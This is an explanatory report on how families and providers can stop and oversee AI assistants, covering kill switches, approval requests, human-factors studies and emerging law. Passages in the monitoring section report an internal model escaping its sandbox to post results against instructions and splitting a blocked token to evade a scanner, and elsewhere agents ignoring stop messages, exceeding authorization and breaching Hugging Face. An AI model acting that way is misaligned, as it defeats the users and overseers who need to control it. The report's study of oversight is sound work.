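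| Decision | A person looked after 3 minutes, but staff were unsure whether the run should stop by itself | A clear rule about who or what gives the order |
| Execution | Someone ended the run by hand | Control Room, in at most 35 seconds |

The published times don't separate the decision from the execution, which together took nearly two and a half hours. The confusion suggests that the decision took most of that time. Control Room would have shortened only the execution.

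In August 2026, OpenAI said it expected the responsible teams to pause an activity if they couldn't conclusively identify a flag as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule applied to training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. If the September run fell under this rule, the pause came about two hours late.

To see what each phase contributes, suppose the household assistant deletes five messages a second from the moment the problem starts. The first row uses the September times. The others assume an alert after 15 minutes and a stop 35 seconds after the order:

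| When someone or something orders the stop | Time from problem to stop | Messages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| As in September | About 165 minutes | 49,500 |
| 30 minutes after the alert | About 46 minutes | 13,700 |
| When a person first looks at the alert | About 19 minutes | 5,600 |
| Automatically, with the alert | Under 16 minutes | 4,700 |

In the last row, 4,500 of the 4,700 deletions happen before the alert. Reducing Control Room's delay from 35 seconds to zero would save at most another 175 messages, so faster detection would save far more.

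OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, though this varies widely between jobs. Automatic stops can also be false alarms. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistaken. A mistaken stop mostly wastes time and computing power in a research job, but with a household assistant it could leave a bill unpaid.

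### Misuse and dependence

A central stop gives a lot of power to whoever controls it. An attacker who gained access could switch off thousands of assistants. A government could press a provider to cut off a critic, and a company could use safety as a pretext for excluding a competitor, as Perplexity in effect accuses Amazon of doing. Several bills in the US Congress would require AI developers to have such a stop, which makes it more urgent to settle who may use it.

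Stopping an assistant can also hurt people when the person ordering the stop means well. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, and that it is unclear whether the software's vendor or the customer's head of IT should have the power to do so. If a vendor stops a company's payroll assistant on the last day of the month, staff may be paid late. Users can also depend on a model personally. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many users complained that the company restored paying subscribers' access within days.

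Failing closed makes this worse, because an attacker who can't seize Control Room but can knock it offline would halt all the research jobs that depend on it. OpenAI accepts that risk for research, but in a consumer service it would affect everyone who depends on an assistant.

Defenders of central stops can reply that a stop doesn't have to cover everyone. Control Room stops one job and leaves the others running. An administrator can disable one agent if it has its own identity, and a bank can suspend only the card token the assistant uses. A system can also log who ordered each stop, when and why, so that a user or auditor can challenge it later.

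Logging overrides addresses much of the worry about misuse, as long as someone other than the person giving the orders can read the log. A log that only the provider sees won't deter the provider. Logging also helps only afterwards. It may show that stopping a payroll run was unjustified, but the wages will already be late.

To use a narrow stop, a provider needs to know where the fault is. If one assistant is following a malicious email, the provider can stop that assistant alone. The GPT-4o update affected everyone who used the model, so stopping individual conversations would have achieved little. If a broad stop is necessary, the provider can still limit the harm by removing only the dangerous abilities. For example, it could block payments and deletions but let the assistant keep reading the calendar. It could also return users to an earlier model, as OpenAI did.

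Requiring more approval for broader stops would also make sense. One person on duty should be able to halt a single agent within seconds, because a mistaken halt is easy to correct. Switching off a model for millions of people could require a second person's agreement, notice to users and a date for review, unless waiting would clearly do more damage. A second approval takes time, but the September case suggests that unclear responsibility can cause much longer delays.

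## What a person needs in order to oversee an assistant

A stop control helps only if somebody notices a problem, understands it and uses the control in time. Summer Yue works on AI alignment and was monitoring her OpenClaw agent from her phone, but it ignored her messages and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Most users know less about their assistant and watch it less closely.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

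Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
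- Self-control: the person can choose any available course of action and follow through, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

All four are matters of degree, and how much of each a person needs depends on the task. A parent with a phone and no training can fall short on any of them:

| Condition | What the parent needs | How the parent can fall short |
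|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A control that changes what happens | The Stop command arrives after the payment has gone out |
| Epistemic access | To know that something is wrong and which control would fix it | The request shows a file name, but not that the file contains the family's tax return |
| Self-control | To read each request and act on it | The thirtieth request of the evening arrives while the parent is cooking |
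| Fitting intentions | To want the risk reduced | The parent mainly wants the bill paid and the phone quiet |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give the person influence, such as a broken stop button. An approval request is a pseudo-option if the harness lets a parallel action through while the request is open, as Khan found in several frameworks. A refusal may not stop the agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, agents look for another path after being denied. Time pressure can also remove causal power. If a message can be recalled for only 30 seconds, a parent who sees the notification after a minute can no longer recall it.

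A person also has to know that a control exists. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by academic researchers in February 2026, reviewed 30 prominent agents and recorded which controls their developers documented. It found no documented way to stop several agents that can act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A control may exist without being documented, but an untrained user is unlikely to find it.

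Epistemic access is harder to get at home than at work. Sterz and colleagues assume that the overseer has ordinary consumer knowledge, such as what a stop button is. A parent knows that much, but probably doesn't know that disconnecting the mailbox in the assistant's settings may leave the assistant's permission valid at Google.

An overseer's self-control fails most easily when nothing is happening. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it. The bias is strongest with reliable systems, because their overseers can reasonably focus on something else. After months without a mistake, an overseer can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

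One person's intentions can conflict, even in a well-meaning household. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Similarly, the parent who checks the plumber's bill also wants it paid tonight.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions together for moral responsibility. On this account, tapping Yes on an approval request that nobody could understand doesn't make a person responsible for the result, although they warn against reading their definition as a legal one. People seem to feel the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the crash than those who had one.

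Employers can strengthen oversight by training people on known system errors, choosing overseers with expertise and designing the job to hold their attention. A family can't realistically do any of this, so the assistant's design has to make up for it.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard argument that a human veto adds value. It describes a machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

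Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average over everything the machine thinks U might be. If the machine waits and the person judges correctly, the person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The veto can't make things worse:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either U or 0, so its average is at least as large as either alternative. If the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The machine therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, and the more uncertain it is, the more it gains by waiting.

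This result is about an ideal machine and doesn't show that a language model will wait. In a deployed assistant, the harness has to enforce the wait. The inequality also measures how much the veto is worth to the family.

Suppose an assistant clears out old files. Each clean-up has a 0.9 probability of being useful, which is worth +10, and a 0.1 probability of deleting the only copy of something important, which is worth −100. If the assistant always acts, the average value is 9 − 10 = −1. If it never acts, the value is 0. If a person vetoes every bad clean-up and no good one, the average value is 9.

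#### When the person makes mistakes

If the parent misses a share m of the bad clean-ups but still blocks no good ones, the value falls to

$$9 - 10m$$

The value falls to zero when m, the share of bad clean-ups the parent misses, reaches 0.9. Above that, the parent would do better to forbid all clean-ups. At m = 1 the parent approves everything, and the value is −1, the same as with no veto.

Real reviewers also block good actions. If they block a share b of them, the value is 9(1 − b) − 10m. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asked to send a file called report.csv. The recipient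 and the tool were permitted, but the agent had built the file from the raw invoice rows.

Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information. The last column puts their error rates into the file example:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests blocked | Median time per decision | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 2.8 |
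| The exact inputs of the tool as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 3.8 |
| The user's original instruction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 4.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 5.3 |

Even the weakest request is better than having no veto or no clean-ups, but it achieves less than a third of what a perfect reviewer would.

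Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for error, but their "noisily rational" person errs mostly when little is at stake. With a moderate amount of noise, that person would allow the −100 clean-up about once in 22,000 times but block the +10 one about a quarter of the time. The volunteers' errors look different because they depended heavily on what the screen showed. If a family can't see that a file is the only copy, they will miss the problem however much the file matters.

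The result also depends on how often actions are bad. If only one clean-up in a thousand goes wrong, letting the assistant act freely is worth about 9.9 per clean-up. With the error rates from the best interface in the experiment, asking first is worth only about 8.6, because the parent loses far more by refusing good clean-ups than by missing bad ones. With these stakes, asking first is better only if more than about 1.8% of actions are bad. The calculation assumes that a blocked clean-up is lost for good, so it overstates the harm of a mistaken refusal that the parent can reverse the next day. It also leaves out the parent's time. Both points affect the threshold, but approval requests for actions that almost never go wrong can still do net harm.

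The share of missed cases would probably not stay at 24% either. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who seldom find anything wrong tend to look less carefully.

#### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion program is an old or a modern one. All four combinations are equally likely:

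| Operating system | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant asks only about the modern program and runs the old one without asking, the average is 1.75. Running the old program does some harm on version 2.0, but a rational person who can't see which program it is would do more harm by refusing it on version 1.0.

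If the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can never do better than to ask first. The assistant should therefore pass on what it has learned before it requests approval. Garber and colleagues also show that in some games, giving the person more information, but still not all of it, makes the best assistant ask less often.

In the benchmark *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. When every consultation is counted, agents exceeded their authorization in 13.9% of the runs in which they asked and 21.7% of those in which they didn't. Asking may have prevented some violations, but models that ask more may also be more careful in general.

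### The time it takes to step in

To interrupt an assistant that is already working, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act. Suppose again that the household assistant is deleting five messages a second, and that a parent looks at the phone every ten minutes:

| Step | Time | Messages deleted meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 minutes on average | 1,500 |
| Understand and decide | 16 to 39 seconds, the medians that Hossain and colleagues measured | About 80 to 190 |
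| Open the app and press Stop | 5 seconds (assumed) | 25 |

Noticing takes by far the longest, so an alert would help more than a quicker Stop button.

Agents that operate a screen can be slow, because they have to look at it, reason and click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes an agent that took 5.8 seconds to click in a colour-matching game, by which time the colours had moved. A person could interrupt an agent at that pace if they were watching the right thing. But in a design study of such agents, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, waiting or stuck on an error. Seven also missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and couldn't correctly recall what the agent had done.

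Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control of an automated car on a motorway when prompted, in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, typically about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 if they had been reading. An assistant deleting five messages a second would delete roughly 10 to 130 messages in 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Drivers have advantages over the parent. They are already in the seat, have a licence, hear a signal, and know what to do when it sounds. Their measured response time also ends when they take control, which may be before they have understood the traffic. The parent may get no signal, and once they open the app they still have to work out what the assistant is doing.

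The parent has another advantage over the driver, because most payments can wait until morning for an answer, while a car at motorway speed can't wait. Approval requests therefore remove the time limit, but the parent has to give each one attention, despite nearly always having good reason to say yes.

### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of usage figures, covering millions of interactions, including sessions with the programming assistant Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve its actions one by one. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

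Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the assistant, but differently, by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who approves nothing in advance can intervene only by interrupting, so part of the rise in interruptions follows from the drop in advance approvals. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

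In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other common reasons included having received enough help or wanting to take the next step themselves. Most of these interruptions were ordinary steering of the work, and the figures don't measure how many harmful actions users caught or missed.

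The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a person who checks after a minute will usually find the turn finished. That is acceptable for code, which people can test before they release it, but a message to a school can't be tested first. Anthropic makes a similar caveat. Claude classified the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

#### Habit or justified trust

*The human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. This rate doesn't show whether people read the requests, because justified trust and habit can produce nearly the same rate. If 95 in every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 95% and someone who always taps Yes approves 100%.

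People say they approve requests out of habit. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when short of time. Before the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. These samples are small or self-selected, and people may not be good judges of their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that 12 people describing their everyday AI use could recall lapses in their oversight but often hadn't noticed them at the time.

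A better test is to include requests that should be refused and see whether people's answers change. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, with the short description, volunteers approved 91.7% of the legitimate requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones, so they weren't tapping Yes at random. With the consequence view, the rates were 85.8% and 24.2%. Similar people distinguished legitimate requests from unsafe ones much better when they had more information, so this part of the problem comes from a lack of information rather than habit. The study can't show the effect of habit, which builds up over weeks, because it covered only 12 requests in 20 minutes.

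Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a similar test with 113 people from outside the software industry, the group most relevant here. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar lounge pass. One group had to review every action. For another, a language model let harmless actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

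| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model screens the actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person's own rules apply | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s, including the time to set the rules |

People in the third group, who wrote their own rules, were less protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People in the first group approved 40% of the same actions. Part of that gap arises because the strictest people in the third group had chosen "never" and saw no requests, but this can't explain why the group blocked less in total. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference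 from the second didn't. Yan is the study's only author and added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended.

All three groups reported a high sense of control. A provider therefore can't use satisfied customers as evidence that its approval requests work.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, probably because they thought it was a good idea. Only 35% let it read private messages. Someone who considers an unrequested action and agrees to it has overseen the assistant properly, so an experiment that counts every such approval as a failure will exaggerate how often oversight fails.

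#### Watching an agent at work

Supervision without approval requests has mixed effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on web pages with manipulative designs such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. This was largely because they were cautious and often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which at home would also leave many errands unfinished.

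Supervisors also followed the agent's path and saw less of the rest of the page. Eight said they kept switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions. A phone can show only one of the two at a time.

Experiencing a failure seems to make people more confident that they would notice the next one. In a survey for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had experienced a particular failure rated it as more noticeable than did those who had never experienced it but thought it plausible. The participants with experience may be right, or they may be thinking only of the failures they caught.

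### Which remedies have evidence behind them

#### Fewer requests, and for riskier actions

One reason for an assistant to ask less often is the time that approvals take. Yan's participants needed about 8 seconds per request when they approved everything, which adds up to more than an hour a day if an assistant makes 500 tool calls. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its interface for developers are irreversible. If the assistant asked only about those, a household would get four requests a day. Nearly half of the calls behind that estimate come from software work, so a household's share may be higher.

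Companies can already reduce the number of permission requests by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. The sandbox must be set up correctly, and the method suits files on a computer better than payments and messages, which have to leave the sandbox to have any effect.

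It is less clear whether fewer requests lead to better answers. In Yan's study, the screening model cut the requests from 18 to 10 and still sent people all seven unrequested actions, but they blocked no more of those actions than the group that saw every request. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the benefit might appear only over a longer period. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who grow more careless with each request. The best policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed approvers tire. They conclude that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are important.

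Choosing those requests is difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A single setting for all households will therefore be wrong for many of them. Automatic screening also misses some cases. Willison considers Claude Code's Auto mode better than constant approvals, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

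A narrower "Always allow" also helps. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system with 16 people who already used AI agents. The system limited every such approval to a specific boundary, such as one folder, whereas the ordinary interface approved the whole tool. With the narrower approval, people who tap the button only to stop the interruptions grant less access.

#### Clearer requests and previews of plans

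The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is the best evidence for changing what a request shows. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. When the same facts were arranged around the consequence, unsafe approvals fell further, from 32.5% to 24.2%. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have had no effect. Where the danger depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement.

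The consequence statement is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. In a separate test without participants, the monitor behind the display detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a family would receive no warning about the rest. Better displays can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which Hossain and colleagues cite, reports that a design that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence.

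Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, as when an assistant books a family's trip in stages. There is less evidence for such previews than for clearer approval requests. A preview also can't include what the assistant decides later, for example after it reads a malicious email, so the harness would have to compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again if they differ.

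#### Spending caps

A cap reduces the damage from each missed case rather than the number of missed cases. Suppose a limit brings the worst loss in the file example down from 100 to 20. The value of the veto becomes 9 − 2m, so attention still helps but matters much less. Even a parent who approves everything now gains 7 on average, where before they lost 1.

Some of the people interviewed for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) came up with their own caps. Some limited how much text an agent could process, and some set a time limit. But the argument for household caps is based on arithmetic and the bank's ability to enforce them, not on controlled studies of families. Joshi recommends that when a run ends for any reason other than normal completion, including a spending cap, the harness should state the reason on the screen. Otherwise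 the family may mistake a half-finished job for a finished one.

#### Monitors that pause the session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a monitor that follows a whole run, pauses it at signs of trouble and alerts the user. The user can review what happened and let the run continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI built it after problems with an internal model that can work for very long periods. In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on the code-sharing site GitHub, as the instructions for its benchmark required. In another, after a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later. A person who saw these steps one at a time might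 have approved each one.

A pause deals with the slowest part of stepping in, because the assistant waits while the parent finds the phone. Published evidence that it works is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, though it says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The users were OpenAI's own staff, who could read and understand a command log.

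Each alert gives a parent one more approval decision to make, and if the monitor is usually wrong, the parent will learn to tap Continue. The alert therefore has to state in plain words what the assistant was about to do and which instruction it would have broken. The session should stay paused if nobody answers.

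## What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law lets a family withdraw consent to some uses of its data and cancel some payments, but hardly any rule in force requires a provider to offer a working Stop button. Most rules that mention stopping cover other kinds of AI, do not apply yet or are still proposals.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed duty. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

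1. understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults,
2. stay aware of automation bias,
3. interpret its output correctly,
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
5. intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The fifth ability includes bringing the system to a halt in a safe state. An assistant that stops with a trip half-booked hasn't left things in good order, but the Act doesn't define a safe state for such cases or set a time limit for halting. Article 14 doesn't cover credentials either, so a system could meet the wording on stopping and keep all its access.

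Article 26 also requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system in their work, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a family isn't one. Nobody has to train the parent who answers the approval requests, even though an untrained person answering on a phone often lacks the information and attention that oversight takes.

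#### Why most household assistants fall outside

The Act classifies two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The second is systems intended for listed purposes, including selecting job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness. The list does not include reading mail, keeping a calendar or paying a plumber.

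Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, so an assistant can be able to empty a mailbox without being high-risk. The same model becomes part of a high-risk system if a company sells it for screening job applications. Anna's employer could take on the provider's duties if it adapted a general assistant for that purpose.

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Six days before the first date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

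The Act gives the European Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind that assistants run on. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. Only the Commission holds this power, so a family can't use it to stop its own assistant.

### Withdrawing consent to the use of data

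Under Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people can withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Before asking for consent, the organization must tell people about this right. The 2020 guidelines on consent from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, add that someone who agreed with a single click must be able to withdraw just as easily. An AI assistant provider that let users consent with two taps but required a phone call to withdraw would break this rule.

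Article 7(3) of the GDPR applies only if consent is the legal basis for using the data. A provider can instead argue that it needs the data to perform its contract with the user, in which case the family has no consent to withdraw. A user who approves an OAuth "consent" screen grants a technical permission, which may or may not also be consent under the GDPR.

The article also sets no deadline for a withdrawal to take effect. The organization must then stop the processing that relied on the consent, and the family can ask it to erase data that it has no other legal ground to keep. It must respond to such a request within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. Earlier processing stays lawful, so the GDPR doesn't oblige anyone to undo a payment or recall a message that the assistant sent before the withdrawal.

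### Withdrawing access to a bank account

Since 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has regulated companies that read bank accounts or start payments for customers. A customer can withdraw consent to a payment until the order becomes irrevocable, usually when the bank receives it. If an outside company starts the payment, the order becomes irrevocable as soon as the customer agrees that the company may start it, which can be before the bank receives the order.

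The family has more time to revoke a scheduled payment. If the assistant has arranged a payment for Friday, the family can usually revoke it until the end of business on Thursday. If the family withdraws consent to a series of payments, the law treats every later payment in that series as unauthorized. The bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it.

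Under PSD2, a company that only reads a customer's account needs the customer's explicit consent, but the bank doesn't have to offer a button for withdrawing it. Technical rules under the directive require the bank to ask the customer to sign in again at least every 180 days for the company to keep reading the account. Access that the customer has forgotten about therefore lapses, although half a year is a very long time to leave an account exposed.

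A planned EU Payment Services Regulation would fill this gap. The Commission's 2023 proposal would require banks to show customers a dashboard of every company with access to their account, let them withdraw each company's access there, and inform the company in real time. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025. Banks don't have to provide the dashboard yet, because the regulation includes a transition period of at least a year and a half.

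In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule on access to account data. Companies that read a customer's account would have to make revoking access as easy as granting it, charge nothing for the revocation and notify the bank. Access would end after a year unless the customer renewed it. In August 2025 the CFPB reopened the rule for revision. Two months later a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the revision was complete, so customers can't yet count on these rights.

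Regulation E, an older American rule on electronic payments, is in force and lets a customer stop a recurring transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. If a customer gives someone a card or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorized until the customer tells the bank they no longer are. Whether an AI assistant counts as such a person is unsettled, but a customer who only disconnects the assistant in its settings, without telling the bank, may have a weaker claim to a refund.

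### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally.

The draft required companion services to provide a convenient exit and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, by button or keyword. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider's staff had to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. The final text may word these duties differently.

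A human takeover of this kind protects a person in a crisis, but it doesn't let the user reverse a payment or cut off the service's access to a mailbox. The rules probably wouldn't cover a household assistant that only handles mail and bills, but they could cover one sold as a companion. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents before the rules took effect, so the rules also led to users losing a service.

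### Shutdown proposals in the United States

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than 100 million dollars at market prices. It would bind any company that offers such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

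A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning that the model produces no more output,
- end users' access to the system,
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use,
- shut the system down.

The department drafting the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. None of the listed steps covers the assistant's credentials at other services or actions those services have already accepted.

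The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the government would have no button of its own, because the company would carry out the order. An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
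2. The Secretary orders measures in proportion to the incident.
3. The company complies "as soon as practicable", preserves the model and its records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. The department verifies this, for example through an audit or an inspection.
5. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

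Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars in damage. They also include any case where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this could cover an assistant that empties a mailbox by mistake, although a national shutdown would be a disproportionate response to one lost mailbox.

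The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes events during structured testing. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this breach began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach.

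On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse.

According to IT Brew, a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. It isn't law either.

#### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order that directed state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order doesn't itself require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*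 (2026).

According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the experts had to assess whether a compulsory kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones, would be feasible and effective, and consider having an independent body verify it continually. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom conceding that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to."

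The resulting recommendations appeared in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and the state's power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system.

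California's power would apply earlier in a crisis than the federal one. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after an incident. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu, says California could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Officials would have to order the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it once the danger has passed. The order would take effect before a court reviews it, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

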